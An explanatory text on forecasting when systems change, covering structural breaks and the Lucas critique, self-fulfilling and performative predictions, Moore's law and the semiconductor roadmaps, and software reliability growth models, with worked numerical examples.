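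A shift in the average level differs from a change in the constant term of a formula. Suppose a device draws 40 + 2 × load watts and its load averages 20, so it draws 80 watts on average. The table compares three possible redesigns.

| Power drawn (watts) | Average at a load of 20 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 + 2 × load | 80 | Original design |
| 30 + 2 × load | 70 | Level only |
| 40 + 3 × load | 100 | Slope and level |
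| 60 + 1 × load | 80 | Slope only |

In the last design, both numbers in the formula are different, but forecasts from the old formula are still right on average. Most improvements to a machine's efficiency would change the average, because loads are rarely negative and the machine uses less power for each unit of load. The average stays the same only when higher fixed consumption happens to offset the lower consumption per unit.

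A change in slope alone is hard to detect because the errors it causes cancel out. Suppose random noise gives the power readings a standard deviation of 5 watts. The average of four errors then has a standard error of 5/√4, or 2.5 watts, so the redesign that lowers the level by 10 watts is easy to detect, since the shift is four times the standard error. The redesign to 60 + load halves the slope instead. If the load in normal use varies around 20 with a standard deviation of 2, this redesign moves a typical reading by only about 2 watts, sometimes up and sometimes down, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 100 readings.

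Hendry demonstrated the problem with a simulated economy of two variables. He ran it 1,000 times for 120 periods each, and halfway through each run he reversed the sign of three of the four slopes while keeping the averages the same. The standard test for a break detected the change in fewer than 25% of runs, even though he supplied the date of the break. A model fitted to all 120 periods mixed the two halves, and some of its estimates of how one variable would respond to the other had the wrong sign.

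Engineers can often avoid this difficulty by choosing the loads themselves. Two readings at a load of 10 and two at 30 would reveal the change to 60 + load as clearly as 100 readings in normal use. An economist, by contrast, can't set a country's interest rate to 10% for a week to measure the slope.

### Forecasting rules that recover after a break

Forecasters can protect themselves against shifts in level without knowing what caused them. Take the redesign that cuts the device's fixed consumption from 40 to 30 watts, and suppose that the forecaster knows each period's load in advance but hasn't heard about the redesign. The old model keeps forecasting 40 + 2 × load. A simple alternative starts from the latest reading and adjusts it only for the change in load:

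next power = latest power + 2 × (next load − latest load)

The redesign takes effect in period 3.

| Period | Load | Actual power | Old model | Error | Latest-reading rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 80 | −10 | 80 | −10 |
| 4 | 12 | 54 | 64 | −10 | 54 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 66 | 76 | −10 | 66 | 0 |

The old model is off by 10 watts in every period after the redesign. The latest-reading rule is off by that amount only once, because the next reading already includes the lower consumption. The rule can't predict the redesign itself, which depends on a decision that the designers may not have made yet.

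This protection comes with larger errors when the data are noisy and the design stays the same. Suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 5 watts and is independent from one period to the next. With no redesign, the old model's mean squared error is 25, the variance of the noise in the next reading. The latest-reading rule has a mean squared error of 50 because it also carries over the noise in the last reading. After the redesign, the old model's mean squared error rises to 25 + 10², or 125. The latest-reading rule's mean squared error is 150 in the first period and 50 from then on.

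Castle and colleagues compare such rules to insurance. Here the premium is an extra squared error of 25, on average, in each normal period. If engineers take five periods to notice the redesign and refit the old model, the old model's squared errors over those periods total 625 on average, compared with 350 for the rule. The difference of 275 offsets the extra error from 11 normal periods, so the rule is better if redesigns come more often than about once every 16 periods. If the noise had a standard deviation above 10 watts, the rule would do worse than the old model even after the redesign.

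A compromise is an intercept correction, which keeps the old model but corrects it by its average error over the last few periods. Averaging over four periods gives a mean squared error of only 31 in normal times, but the forecasts take four periods to recover fully. Lucas noted that economic forecasters already used this method. He credited it with making the Wharton team's forecasts more accurate than those from the published version of its model.

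Starting a forecast from the latest reading adds less error when disturbances persist, as they do in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, than it does for the device, where noise doesn't carry over from one period to the next.

Evidence from real forecasts fits this trade-off. Hendry cites a comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen of the Norwegian central bank's economic model with simpler methods, one of which assumed that each variable would keep changing by its latest amount. That method did worst when forecasting 12 quarters at once. When the researchers split the same data into three periods of four quarters and started afresh in each, it did best more often than any other method, because it could pick up recent breaks at each new start. The central bank's model did well over the full 12 quarters, but it was given the true future values of the variables it took from outside.

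### What do Lucas and Hendry disagree about?

Lucas and Hendry agree that forecasting accuracy is a poor test of a model that governments use to compare policies. Lucas admired the short-term forecasts of his time and thought his argument only occasionally mattered for them. But he warned that good forecasts don't prove a model can predict the effect of a new policy, and Hendry adds that bad forecasts don't prove it can't. After the device's fixed consumption falls from 40 to 30 watts, the old model's power forecasts are wrong every time, but it still correctly predicts that five more units of load will use ten more watts. Someone deciding whether to add that load needs only the ten-watt figure. A method that just repeats the last power reading might forecast better in a typical week, but it can't predict the effect of adding load.

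Lucas and Hendry disagree mainly about how much people change their behaviour when a policy rule changes. In Lucas's model, people understand the new rule and adjust to it. Hendry thinks they can't know enough to do this in an economy that shifts unexpectedly, and that sensible people will use simple forecasting rules based on recent data. Such a rule can stay the same under a new policy, even though its forecasts change. Hendry also accuses Lucas of confusing a new value of a policy variable with a new rule for setting it. A model that already includes the tax rate may predict the effect of a higher rate well.

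Lucas's evidence comes mostly from theory. The figures for the tax credit are calculated from an assumed model rather than measured, and they depend on firms adjusting all their equipment within a year. He says the ratio of 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays. He also points out that forecasters kept refitting their equations and rarely used data from before 1947, as if they didn't trust the coefficients to stay the same. This suggests that the coefficients were drifting but doesn't show why, and Lucas notes that technological change can cause drift too.

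Hendry cites a 1995 review by Ericsson and Irons that found little empirical evidence of the effect Lucas described. He also mentions a model of British consumer spending that he published with colleagues in 1978. Its adjustments for changes in purchase tax later correctly predicted the effects of introducing value added tax and of doubling it in 1979. In that case, a relation estimated under one tax also worked under another, but this is a single success reported by Hendry, who helped build the model.

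Hendry's own simulation weakens the argument from missing evidence. If the standard test misses at least three-quarters of large changes in slope, researchers could fail to find the effect even if it were common. Hendry accepts that such changes may have gone unnoticed because they did little harm to forecasts, but could still lead to bad policy advice. He expects new policies to expose the mistakes quickly, since most policies also shift averages, but concedes this is "cold comfort to the policy maker" who has already acted on the advice.

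The two explanations can also apply to the same failure. Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In a simple version of his model,

output = normal output + c × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% inflation brings extra output of 2c. A government that sees this pattern may try to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Once people expect 4%, the extra output disappears and forecasts from the old pattern are too high by 2c every year. The slope c hasn't changed, but the level has shifted, as Hendry's account predicts. It shifted because people adapted to a new policy, as Lucas argued. Hendry allows that changes in people's reactions might cause such shifts.

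In engineering, a test can often separate the physical effect of a change from the designers' response to it. For example, an engineer can put the 75 watt-hour battery into the old laptop and confirm that it runs for 7.5 hours, but this doesn't show how bright the designers will make the next laptop's screen.

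## Can a forecast stay true once designers act on it?

The designers of the next laptop may choose its screen brightness after reading a forecast of its running time. If the forecast is five hours and they want six, they can dim the screen, which will make the forecast wrong. A prediction can also cause the outcome it describes. Robert Merton, the sociologist who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", gave the example of a run on the Last National Bank in 1932. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of it out and can't pay everyone at once, so it fails. Patomäki, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, takes Merton's general point to be that a public prediction becomes part of the situation and affects what happens next.

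A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. Patomäki reproduces Henshel's classification, which separates forecasts of a direction from forecasts of an exact number. If a central bank forecasts that inflation will rise to 4%, workers may ask for higher wages and firms may raise their prices, which makes a rise more likely. But these reactions may push inflation to 6%, so the forecast would be right about the direction but wrong about the number. A self-defeating forecast makes its own outcome less likely, and Henshel expects this to make both the direction and the number less accurate.

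### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any published forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction in advance. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short modern version of their argument.

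Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is true if p = R(p). Suppose a factory publishes the chance that a shipment of parts will arrive late. If it publishes a chance of zero, managers do nothing and the real chance is 60%. The higher the published figure, the more they do to speed up the shipment, so that

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

A forecast of 60% is wrong, because the managers' efforts then cut the chance to 30%. An accurate forecast p must equal the chance that results from publishing it, so p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. If the factory publishes 40%, the managers' efforts lower the chance from 60% to 40%.

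Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph with p along the bottom and R(p) up the side, true forecasts lie on the diagonal. The outcome can't be below 0 or above 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. Since the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

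The proof doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know R. She might publish a figure, observe how many shipments arrive late and publish that share next time. The table shows the results for the managers above and for a second group who react three times as strongly, so that R(p) = 1 − 1.5p while this is above zero. The true forecast is 40% in both cases.

| Forecast | Mild reaction | Strong reaction |
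|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 44% |
| Second | 30% | 34% |
| Third | 45% | 49% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 26.5% |
| Fifth | 41.25% | 60.25% |

With the mild reaction, each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts approach 40%. With the strong reaction, each error is one and a half times the size of the last, so the forecasts move away from 40% even though the first was only four points off. The forecaster can fix this by moving only halfway from her previous forecast to the latest outcome. Her forecasts would then go from 44% to 39% and then to 40.25%.

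No method of updating can find a true forecast if none exists. Suppose managers act only when the published forecast reaches 50%, and then cut the chance of delay from 60% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% leads to a 60% chance of delay, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a 20% chance. The most accurate forecast is just under 50%, which is off by about ten points. But publishing 50% is better for the factory, even though it is off by 30 points, because it prevents most of the delays.

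Design decisions often have this form, because a team either fits a larger fan or doesn't. Combining many decisions can make the response smoother. If managers' thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the average outcome in that range is R(p) = 1.4 − 2p, and a forecast of about 47% is true. However, the response is so steep that simple updating would move the forecast away from that value.

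There can also be several true forecasts. Let p be the forecast share of depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose that the share who actually withdraw is R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all come true. If the bank's forecaster publishes 40%, about 35% withdraw, and if she publishes 60%, about 65% do. If she keeps replacing her forecast with the latest result, it moves towards zero in the first case and towards a full run in the second. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both be perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't show which one she should have published.

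### Models that change their own data

The theory of 1954 concerns a single public forecast, but many machine-learning models make a separate prediction for each person or object. For example, a bank's model may predict that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave a name and a general theory to this problem, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict.

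Let θ stand for the model's settings. In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result when people use the model with settings θ. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, there are two ways to define a good model:

stable: θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

optimal: θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

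A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Each toss has a visible mark, X, that is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the feedback. The table gives the results for tosses marked +1, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

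| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model gives the right probability. The optimal model overstates it by almost seven points but still has a lower error, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A chipmaker that forecasts its own release dates could steer similarly by holding back a chip that is ready early.

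Retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough. The exact condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in θ. The shift is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The constant γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the slope of the error. If the settings of two models differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, and the settings that fit those data best differ by at most εdβ/γ. When this last bound is less than d, every round of retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge on the only stable point.

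The late deliveries fit the same formula. If the model is a single number p and its error is half the squared difference between p and the outcome, γ and β are both 1 and ε is the steepness of the managers' reaction. Retraining converges when ε is 0.5 and fails when it is 1.5. When managers act only at a threshold of 50%, no finite ε exists, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can shift the outcome by 40 points.

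Perdomo and colleagues tested their methods on a real dataset but simulated how people would react. Their experiments show how retraining behaves under an assumed reaction, but they don't measure how strongly people respond to real models. The condition is useful only if someone can estimate that response.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), classifies problems by how much the model's owner knows about the distribution map. An owner who can accurately simulate people's reactions can find a nearly optimal model before releasing it. Others have to learn from each release. They can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data its release produced. To check that it is optimal, they would need to know how every other model would have performed on the data its own release would have produced.

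The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so releasing the same model twice must produce the same data, whatever happened in between. This may be reasonable for drivers who follow a navigation system, since they choose a route again each day, but it is a poor assumption for engineers. If they fit a larger fan after a forecast of overheating, the fan stays in the machine when the forecaster withdraws the warning. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe "stateful" versions of the theory that drop the assumption.

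Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. The districts want these predictions to turn out wrong. Forecasters of engineering faults are often in the same position, so a low rate of correct warnings can mean either that the warnings were bad or that people used them to prevent the faults.

### Which forecast was Moore's law?

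Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that may have come true because people acted on it. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the first version in 1965. He reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making it, but also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the whole chip. At any given time, therefore, some number of components minimizes the cost of each one. Moore plotted this number for the few years on record, found that it had doubled every year and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, reports that a memory chip due for release that year did contain almost 65,000.

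In 1975 Moore reduced his predicted rate to a doubling every two years. According to Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, he attributed a factor of about 640 in the growth so far to larger chips and finer lines, and a factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices. He thought cleverer circuits and devices could add only another factor of four. Moore therefore used his knowledge of the causes to predict a structural break when the past trend showed no sign of one.

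He predicted the new rate correctly but expected the slowdown too late. He thought yearly doubling would last until about 1980 because a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, was still on its way to market. That memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost at once. Five years of yearly doubling would have multiplied the number of components by 32, while five years at the slower rate would have multiplied it by 5.7. If the slowdown began in 1975, his forecast for 1980 was nearly six times too high, and his forecasts for later years would have been too high by the same factor.

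These early forecasts probably had little effect on the industry. Moore later said he didn't think anyone was planning their business around the 1975 version. He also knew about chips his company had not yet released, which made his forecasts look more far-sighted to outsiders than they were.

People have since used the name "Moore's law" for several different rates. Schaller says Moore adopted the official doubling time of 18 months in a 1975 speech, while Kyu reports two years from the same speech. The density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. Over ten years, density would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year, 100-fold if every 18 months, 32-fold if every two years and 25-fold if every 26 months. Someone who chooses among these rates afterwards can nearly always say that Moore's law held.

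How regular the trend looks also depends on which chips are plotted. Moore's 1975 graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only chips close to the greatest complexity possible at the time and couldn't find any from those years. His business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without explaining this, so it looked like a record of chips in general. Including chips from the missing years would have made the graph less regular.

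### The chip industry's roadmaps

From the 1990s the industry planned openly around Moore's law. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in the chip market in the mid-1980s, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association wanted to use research money more efficiently. It sponsored a first technology roadmap in 1992 and a fuller one in 1994. Schaller quotes the 1994 roadmap as stating that "a central assumption" was that the industry would continue to follow Moore's law. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and new editions of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) appeared until 2015. A successor with a broader agenda, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, published its first report in 2017.

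Each edition covered 15 years, or about five generations of chips. Working groups of specialists listed the values hundreds of properties would need to have in each year. Kyu explains that the early roadmaps aimed to quadruple the number of bits on a memory chip every three years. This equals a doubling every 18 months, which is slower than Moore's 1965 forecast but faster than his 1975 one.

A shared timetable can help because no chipmaker can move to finer lines alone. It needs new circuit-printing machines, materials and test equipment from different suppliers. If the maker of the printing machines prepares for 2004 and the maker of the light-sensitive coating prepares for 2006, the machines stand idle for two years. In his lecture *The Technology Roadmap*, Andrew Kahng, who helped to lead the roadmap's work on chip design, described the roadmap as an "enabling mechanism for Moore's Law"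 that kept many industries in step (Kahng, 2010). Each supplier has more reason to meet the date if it expects the others to meet it too, which explains more specifically than optimism does why a target can be self-fulfilling.

Firms also influenced the roadmap. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) contains tables revised to reflect the industry's rapid pace at the time. When a committee changes its figures to match what firms are already doing, later agreement between the two is weak evidence that firms followed the committee.

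The tables used colours to show how well engineers understood each step. White meant they had a solution ready for manufacturing, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant they knew of none. People in the industry called a column of red cells the red brick wall. In a set of slides, Kahng (2002) instead defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

Memory cells, the tiny circuits that each hold one bit, are the clearest success that Kyu describes. In 2001 the wall for their size was 12 years away. Researchers already knew that shrinking the existing design would not be enough, so they started early on alternatives. By 2007 they had a solution, which relied on a radical change in the structure of the transistor, and it was in use by 2013. Readers can check the figures along the way in Kyu's table of successive editions.

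| Edition | Cell area given for 2013 (nm²) | Cell area given for 2017 (nm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 | – |
| 2003 | 6,100 | 2,500 |
| 2005 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2007 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 3,840 | 1,300 |
| 2011 | 3,140 | 1,300 |
| 2013 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 2017 | – | 2,650 |

The figure that each edition gives for its own year is the closest thing in the table to a real outcome. The 2003 edition's forecast of cell area, made 14 years ahead, was within 6% of the 2017 value. The 2011 edition's forecast, made only six years ahead, was half the 2017 value. Cell area fell by about 24% a year from 2001 to 2013, but by only 13% a year over the next four years. The later editions' forecasts were based on a recent burst of progress that soon ended. By 2017, the red brick wall was only four years away.

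### Why did clock speeds miss the roadmap?

The roadmaps did much worse on clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could raise clock speed by shrinking their transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out that if engineers divide every dimension of a circuit and its voltage by the same factor k, each circuit switches k times faster and uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many circuits fit into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With k = √2, a new generation has twice as many transistors and runs 41% faster without getting hotter.

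This stops working if the voltage can't fall. A circuit's switching power is proportional to its capacitance, its frequency and the square of its voltage. Shrinking divides the capacitance by k, so if the frequency still rises by a factor of k and the voltage stays the same, each circuit uses the same power. Twice as many circuits in the same area then produce twice as much heat. Kyu notes that lower voltages needed fundamental changes in the transistor to limit leakage current.

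The table in Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) gives an on-chip clock speed of 1.7 GHz for 2001 and 6.7 GHz for 2007, a doubling every three years. The 2007 edition started its projection from 4.7 GHz, 30% below the earlier figure, and cut the expected growth from about 17% a year to about 8%. Over 15 years, 4.7 GHz would grow to about 50 GHz at 17% a year, but to 15 GHz at 8%. Editions in the early 2010s cut the rate again, to about 4%. Even at 8%, clock speeds would have reached 10 GHz by 2017, but Kyu, writing after that year's roadmap, describes current clock rates only as often greater than 3 GHz.

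These cuts came after the slowdown was visible. In slides from December 2006, Naffziger (2006) showed that the rapid growth in processor frequency had already levelled off and gave power limits as one cause. Iwai (2009) also named power consumption as the limiting factor. Yet in July 2005 Bob Doering, who represented American chipmakers on the roadmap committee, called the new proposal "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures of scaling, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). His comment shows that the committee was not preparing for a general slowdown, but he isn't quoted as saying which measures he meant, so we can't tell from it whether the committee was raising its figures for clock speed as real progress slowed.

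The specialists already knew about the heat problem. Earlier editions had given several reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling with every generation, including the cost of cooling chips that split their work into very many short steps. But they did not add a limit on the chip's total power until 2007, and that limit affects every way of raising the clock speed.

### Forecasts or targets?

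Whether the clock speeds count as a failed forecast depends on what the committee meant by them. The foreword to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) presents the roadmap as both a prediction of the industry's main trends and a guide for the industry as it tries to extend its past progress, so the figures could be both forecasts and targets. By contrast, the cover of ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) limits the document's purpose to "technology assessment only", without regard to the commercial prospects of individual products.

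The working groups often started from a desired result. For the 2007 transistor figures, they used a detailed device model and looked for combinations of properties that would meet key targets for performance and leakage, according to Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008). This kind of calculation shows what properties a transistor would need for its speed to keep rising by 17% a year, but not how likely it is that anyone will make one.

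In the same edition, the group responsible for transistors kept its speed target at 17% growth a year, while the group responsible for chip design cut clock speed growth to 8% a year because it expected an affordable chip to use no more than 200 watts. The two rates had been the same in 2005. After 2007, the difference between them showed how much transistor speed the designers expected to give up to save power.

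Calling all the figures targets would excuse the clock speeds, but the memory cells would then be no evidence of foresight. Scoring the entries in each table by colour would be fairer. A white entry relies on a solution that engineers already have, so a miss is a forecasting error. For a red entry, the committee has said in advance that nobody knows how to reach the value. A high success rate for red entries would be more interesting than one for white entries, because it would mean that researchers regularly found solutions by the date the industry needed them. But it wouldn't show whether the date had made them work faster.

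### Belief, competition or physics?

Schaller collects the best-known claims that Moore's law was self-fulfilling. Moore said that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Carver Mead, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, called it a matter of "human belief" and thought Moore had given engineers permission to believe that progress would continue. Schaller adds that software makers came to count on faster chips. Microsoft Word grew from 27,000 lines of code in its first version to about 2 million by the mid-1990s, and people who wanted the latest version needed a computer that could run it. Their purchases then paid for the next generation of chips.

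This evidence is mostly what people in the industry said about their own motives. They were in a good position to know, but Moore's remark also supports another explanation. If a rival will double the capacity of its chips in two years, a company has to match it whether or not anyone has published a forecast.

The history of memory chips fits this explanation well. In the late 1970s American firms tried to use the 64-kilobit generation to prepare for the one after it, and met technical problems that delayed them. Japanese firms enlarged their older designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. If the American firms had been alone, the whole generation would probably have come late. The Japanese government had also supported joint research by five companies from 1976 to 1979. This was more than a decade before the first roadmap, so the roadmaps can't have set the pace then.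 Companies may still have had Moore's curve in mind, though the price advantage of arriving first was enough reason to hurry.

Physics explains why the effort succeeded for so long. Moore said that making things smaller made everything better at once, with few trade-offs, and Dennard's scaling rules show why. Most technologies lack this advantage. A larger laptop battery, for example, runs longer but weighs more. In 1972, Mead and his colleagues published an analysis of how far transistors could shrink, so the belief he later described rested partly on a calculation.

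Noyce predicted in 1977 that costs were more likely than the laws of physics to stop circuits from shrinking. Kyu reports that the price of a chip factory has doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. Fewer and fewer companies could afford one, and many chose to design chips and pay a specialist such as the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. The roadmaps left out market conditions, which Kyu regards as one of the main differences between them and companies' own plans.

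Clock speed is the best evidence against a strong version of the belief theory. The same companies worked on it under the same roadmap, with an equally official target and decades of success behind them. Progress still slowed when voltage stopped falling as it had before. Belief and coordination may have helped the industry use what was physically possible, but they couldn't overcome physical limits. Technologies with no comparable roadmap have also had steady cost trends, so a published target isn't necessary for regular progress.

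### What would show that the target raised the pace?

Meeting a target doesn't show that the target had any effect. Let t be the yearly growth set as a target in an industry's roadmap, and R(t) the growth that follows. Suppose that R(t) = 0.1 + 0.75t in one industry, where the target strongly affects growth, and R(t) = 0.4 in another, where nobody reads the roadmap. If both targets are 40%, both industries grow by 40%. The difference appears only when the targets change. If both are 50%, the first industry grows by 47.5% and the second still grows by 40%.

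The chip roadmaps rarely provided such a change, because their committees set the targets by extending the past trend. One possible test compares the periods before and after the first roadmap of 1992. By Kyu's figures, Intel's main processor had 275,000 transistors in October 1985 and 3.1 million in March 1993, a doubling about every 25 months. By May 2004 it had 140 million, a doubling about every 24 months. The roadmaps therefore didn't speed up growth much. However, they may have prevented a slowdown, since each generation was harder to make than the last. The Semiconductor Industry Association said it started the roadmaps to prevent one.

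The size of memory cells provides a slightly better test, because the committee made its target much stricter in 2009. It cut the target area for 2013 from 6,100 to 3,840 nm², and the 2013 edition gave 4,700. That result lies between the old and new targets, as we would expect if the stricter target had pushed companies to make smaller cells. But the committee may have tightened the target because it had heard about progress in their laboratories. It also cut the target for 2017 from 2,400 to 1,300 nm², and the eventual area was 2,650, slightly worse than the old target. The stricter target made no visible difference in that case, though cells might have been even larger without it.

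Kyu's history also suggests a comparison group. The first roadmaps covered only CMOS, the standard way of making silicon chips, although companies still used other processes for radio circuits and the fastest electronics. CMOS later overtook those processes because they couldn't shrink at the same pace. We would expect this if the roadmap succeeded as a target, but the committee chose CMOS because it already had more than 75% of the market, so it would have attracted most of the research money even without a roadmap.

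Better evidence would come from targets that changed for reasons unrelated to technical progress. For instance, the early roadmaps worked in three-year steps, and a committee that rounds dates to fit them may move one milestone a year earlier and another a year later. If the targets influenced companies, the first technology should tend to arrive earlier than engineers had privately estimated, and the second later. To test this, researchers would need those private estimates, written before the roadmap appeared, and the companies' research budgets from before and after. If a supplier moved its spending a year earlier when only the published date had changed, that would be direct evidence that the target had an effect.

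## Can failures be predicted while engineers are repairing the faults?

Software testers react to every failure, whereas chip companies had years to react to a roadmap. The testers look for the fault, repair the code and run the program again. The failure record therefore comes from slightly different versions of the program, and it contains the least evidence about the newest one, which hasn't failed yet. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and repair its faults. If repairs lower the rate in a regular way, forecasters can extend the pattern to predict the next version's failure rate.

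### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models of reliability growth in 1972. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains, it assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, N, and that each fault causes failures at the same constant rate, φ. Each failure leads to an immediate repair, which removes one fault and adds none. After i repairs,

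failure rate = φ(N − i)

Suppose a program starts with 20 faults that each cause 0.01 failures an hour. At first it fails 0.2 times an hour, or once every five hours. After 15 repairs, five faults remain and it fails 0.05 times an hour, or once every 20 hours. Finding the first 15 faults takes about 131 hours of running time on average. Finding the last five takes another 228 hours, because testers find faults when the program fails, and it fails less often as faults are repaired.

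A real forecaster knows neither N nor φ and has to estimate both from the times between failures. If those times lengthen quickly, she infers that few faults remain.

### Faults of different sizes

This inference goes wrong if some faults cause far more failures than others. Suppose the program again has 20 faults and fails 0.2 times an hour, but four large faults cause 0.04 failures an hour each and 16 small ones cause 0.0025 each. Testers will usually meet the large ones first. Once they have repaired all four, the rate has fallen to 0.04, a drop of 0.04 per repair. A forecaster who assumes equal faults will conclude that only one fault remains, when there are still 16 and the next repair will lower the rate only to 0.0375.

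Real faults can differ even more. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data that E. N. Adams of IBM published in 1984 on some large systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. If customers ran 10,000 copies day and night, such a fault would cause an error about twice a year, but a test team with a few machines would almost certainly never see it.

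Later models allow for unequal faults. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) ranks the faults by size and makes each one's failure rate a fixed fraction of the one before. An older approach doesn't count faults at all. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the failure records of several kinds of machinery formed nearly straight lines on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army, turned this into a probability model in 1974. The expected number of failures by time t is

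N(t) = k·t^β

and the current failure rate is βN(t)/t. Reliability grows if β is less than 1. With β = 0.5, for example, the number of failures doubles only when the running time quadruples. The power law never predicts a last fault, whereas the Jelinski–Moranda model always does.

Littlewood and Strigini report data from testing a military-style command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at each stage.

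| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first and last rows, the program became 3.6 times as reliable but needed almost 12 times as much total running time. Littlewood and Strigini have consistently seen such diminishing returns in their work. Testers remove the large faults early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less.

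The same record allows a rough test of how well two models would have predicted later failures from earlier ones. A Jelinski–Moranda curve drawn through the 40th and 80th failures implies that the program had only 98 faults and so could fail at most 98 times. This was too optimistic, because the program failed 130 times. A power law drawn through the same two points was too pessimistic. It predicts the 130th failure at a running time of about 46,700, but that failure came at 74,364. Fitting the curves to every failure time would use the data better, and another program might reverse the result.

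Littlewood and Strigini say that no single growth model is accurate for all programs and that nobody can choose the best one in advance. They propose running several models on the same program, comparing each prediction with the next failure and gradually learning which to trust. Forecasters can also recalibrate a model. If failures it gave a 30% chance have happened half the time, they replace its 30% with 50%. Both methods need many failures, so they work best for programs that still fail often.

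### Bad repairs and new features

Most reliability growth models treat repairs as perfect or average out the occasional setback. They can easily include repairs that do nothing, since these only slow progress. Repairs that introduce new faults are harder to model because there is no limit to how much damage a new fault can do.

Suppose one repair in 20 introduces a fault that causes 0.05 failures an hour. Each repair then adds an average of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, failures an hour. This is trivial when testers remove a fault that causes 0.04 failures an hour, but it cancels out the benefit of removing one of the small faults in the earlier example. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's evidence that some large systems reach a point after which another repair is as likely to make the software worse as better.

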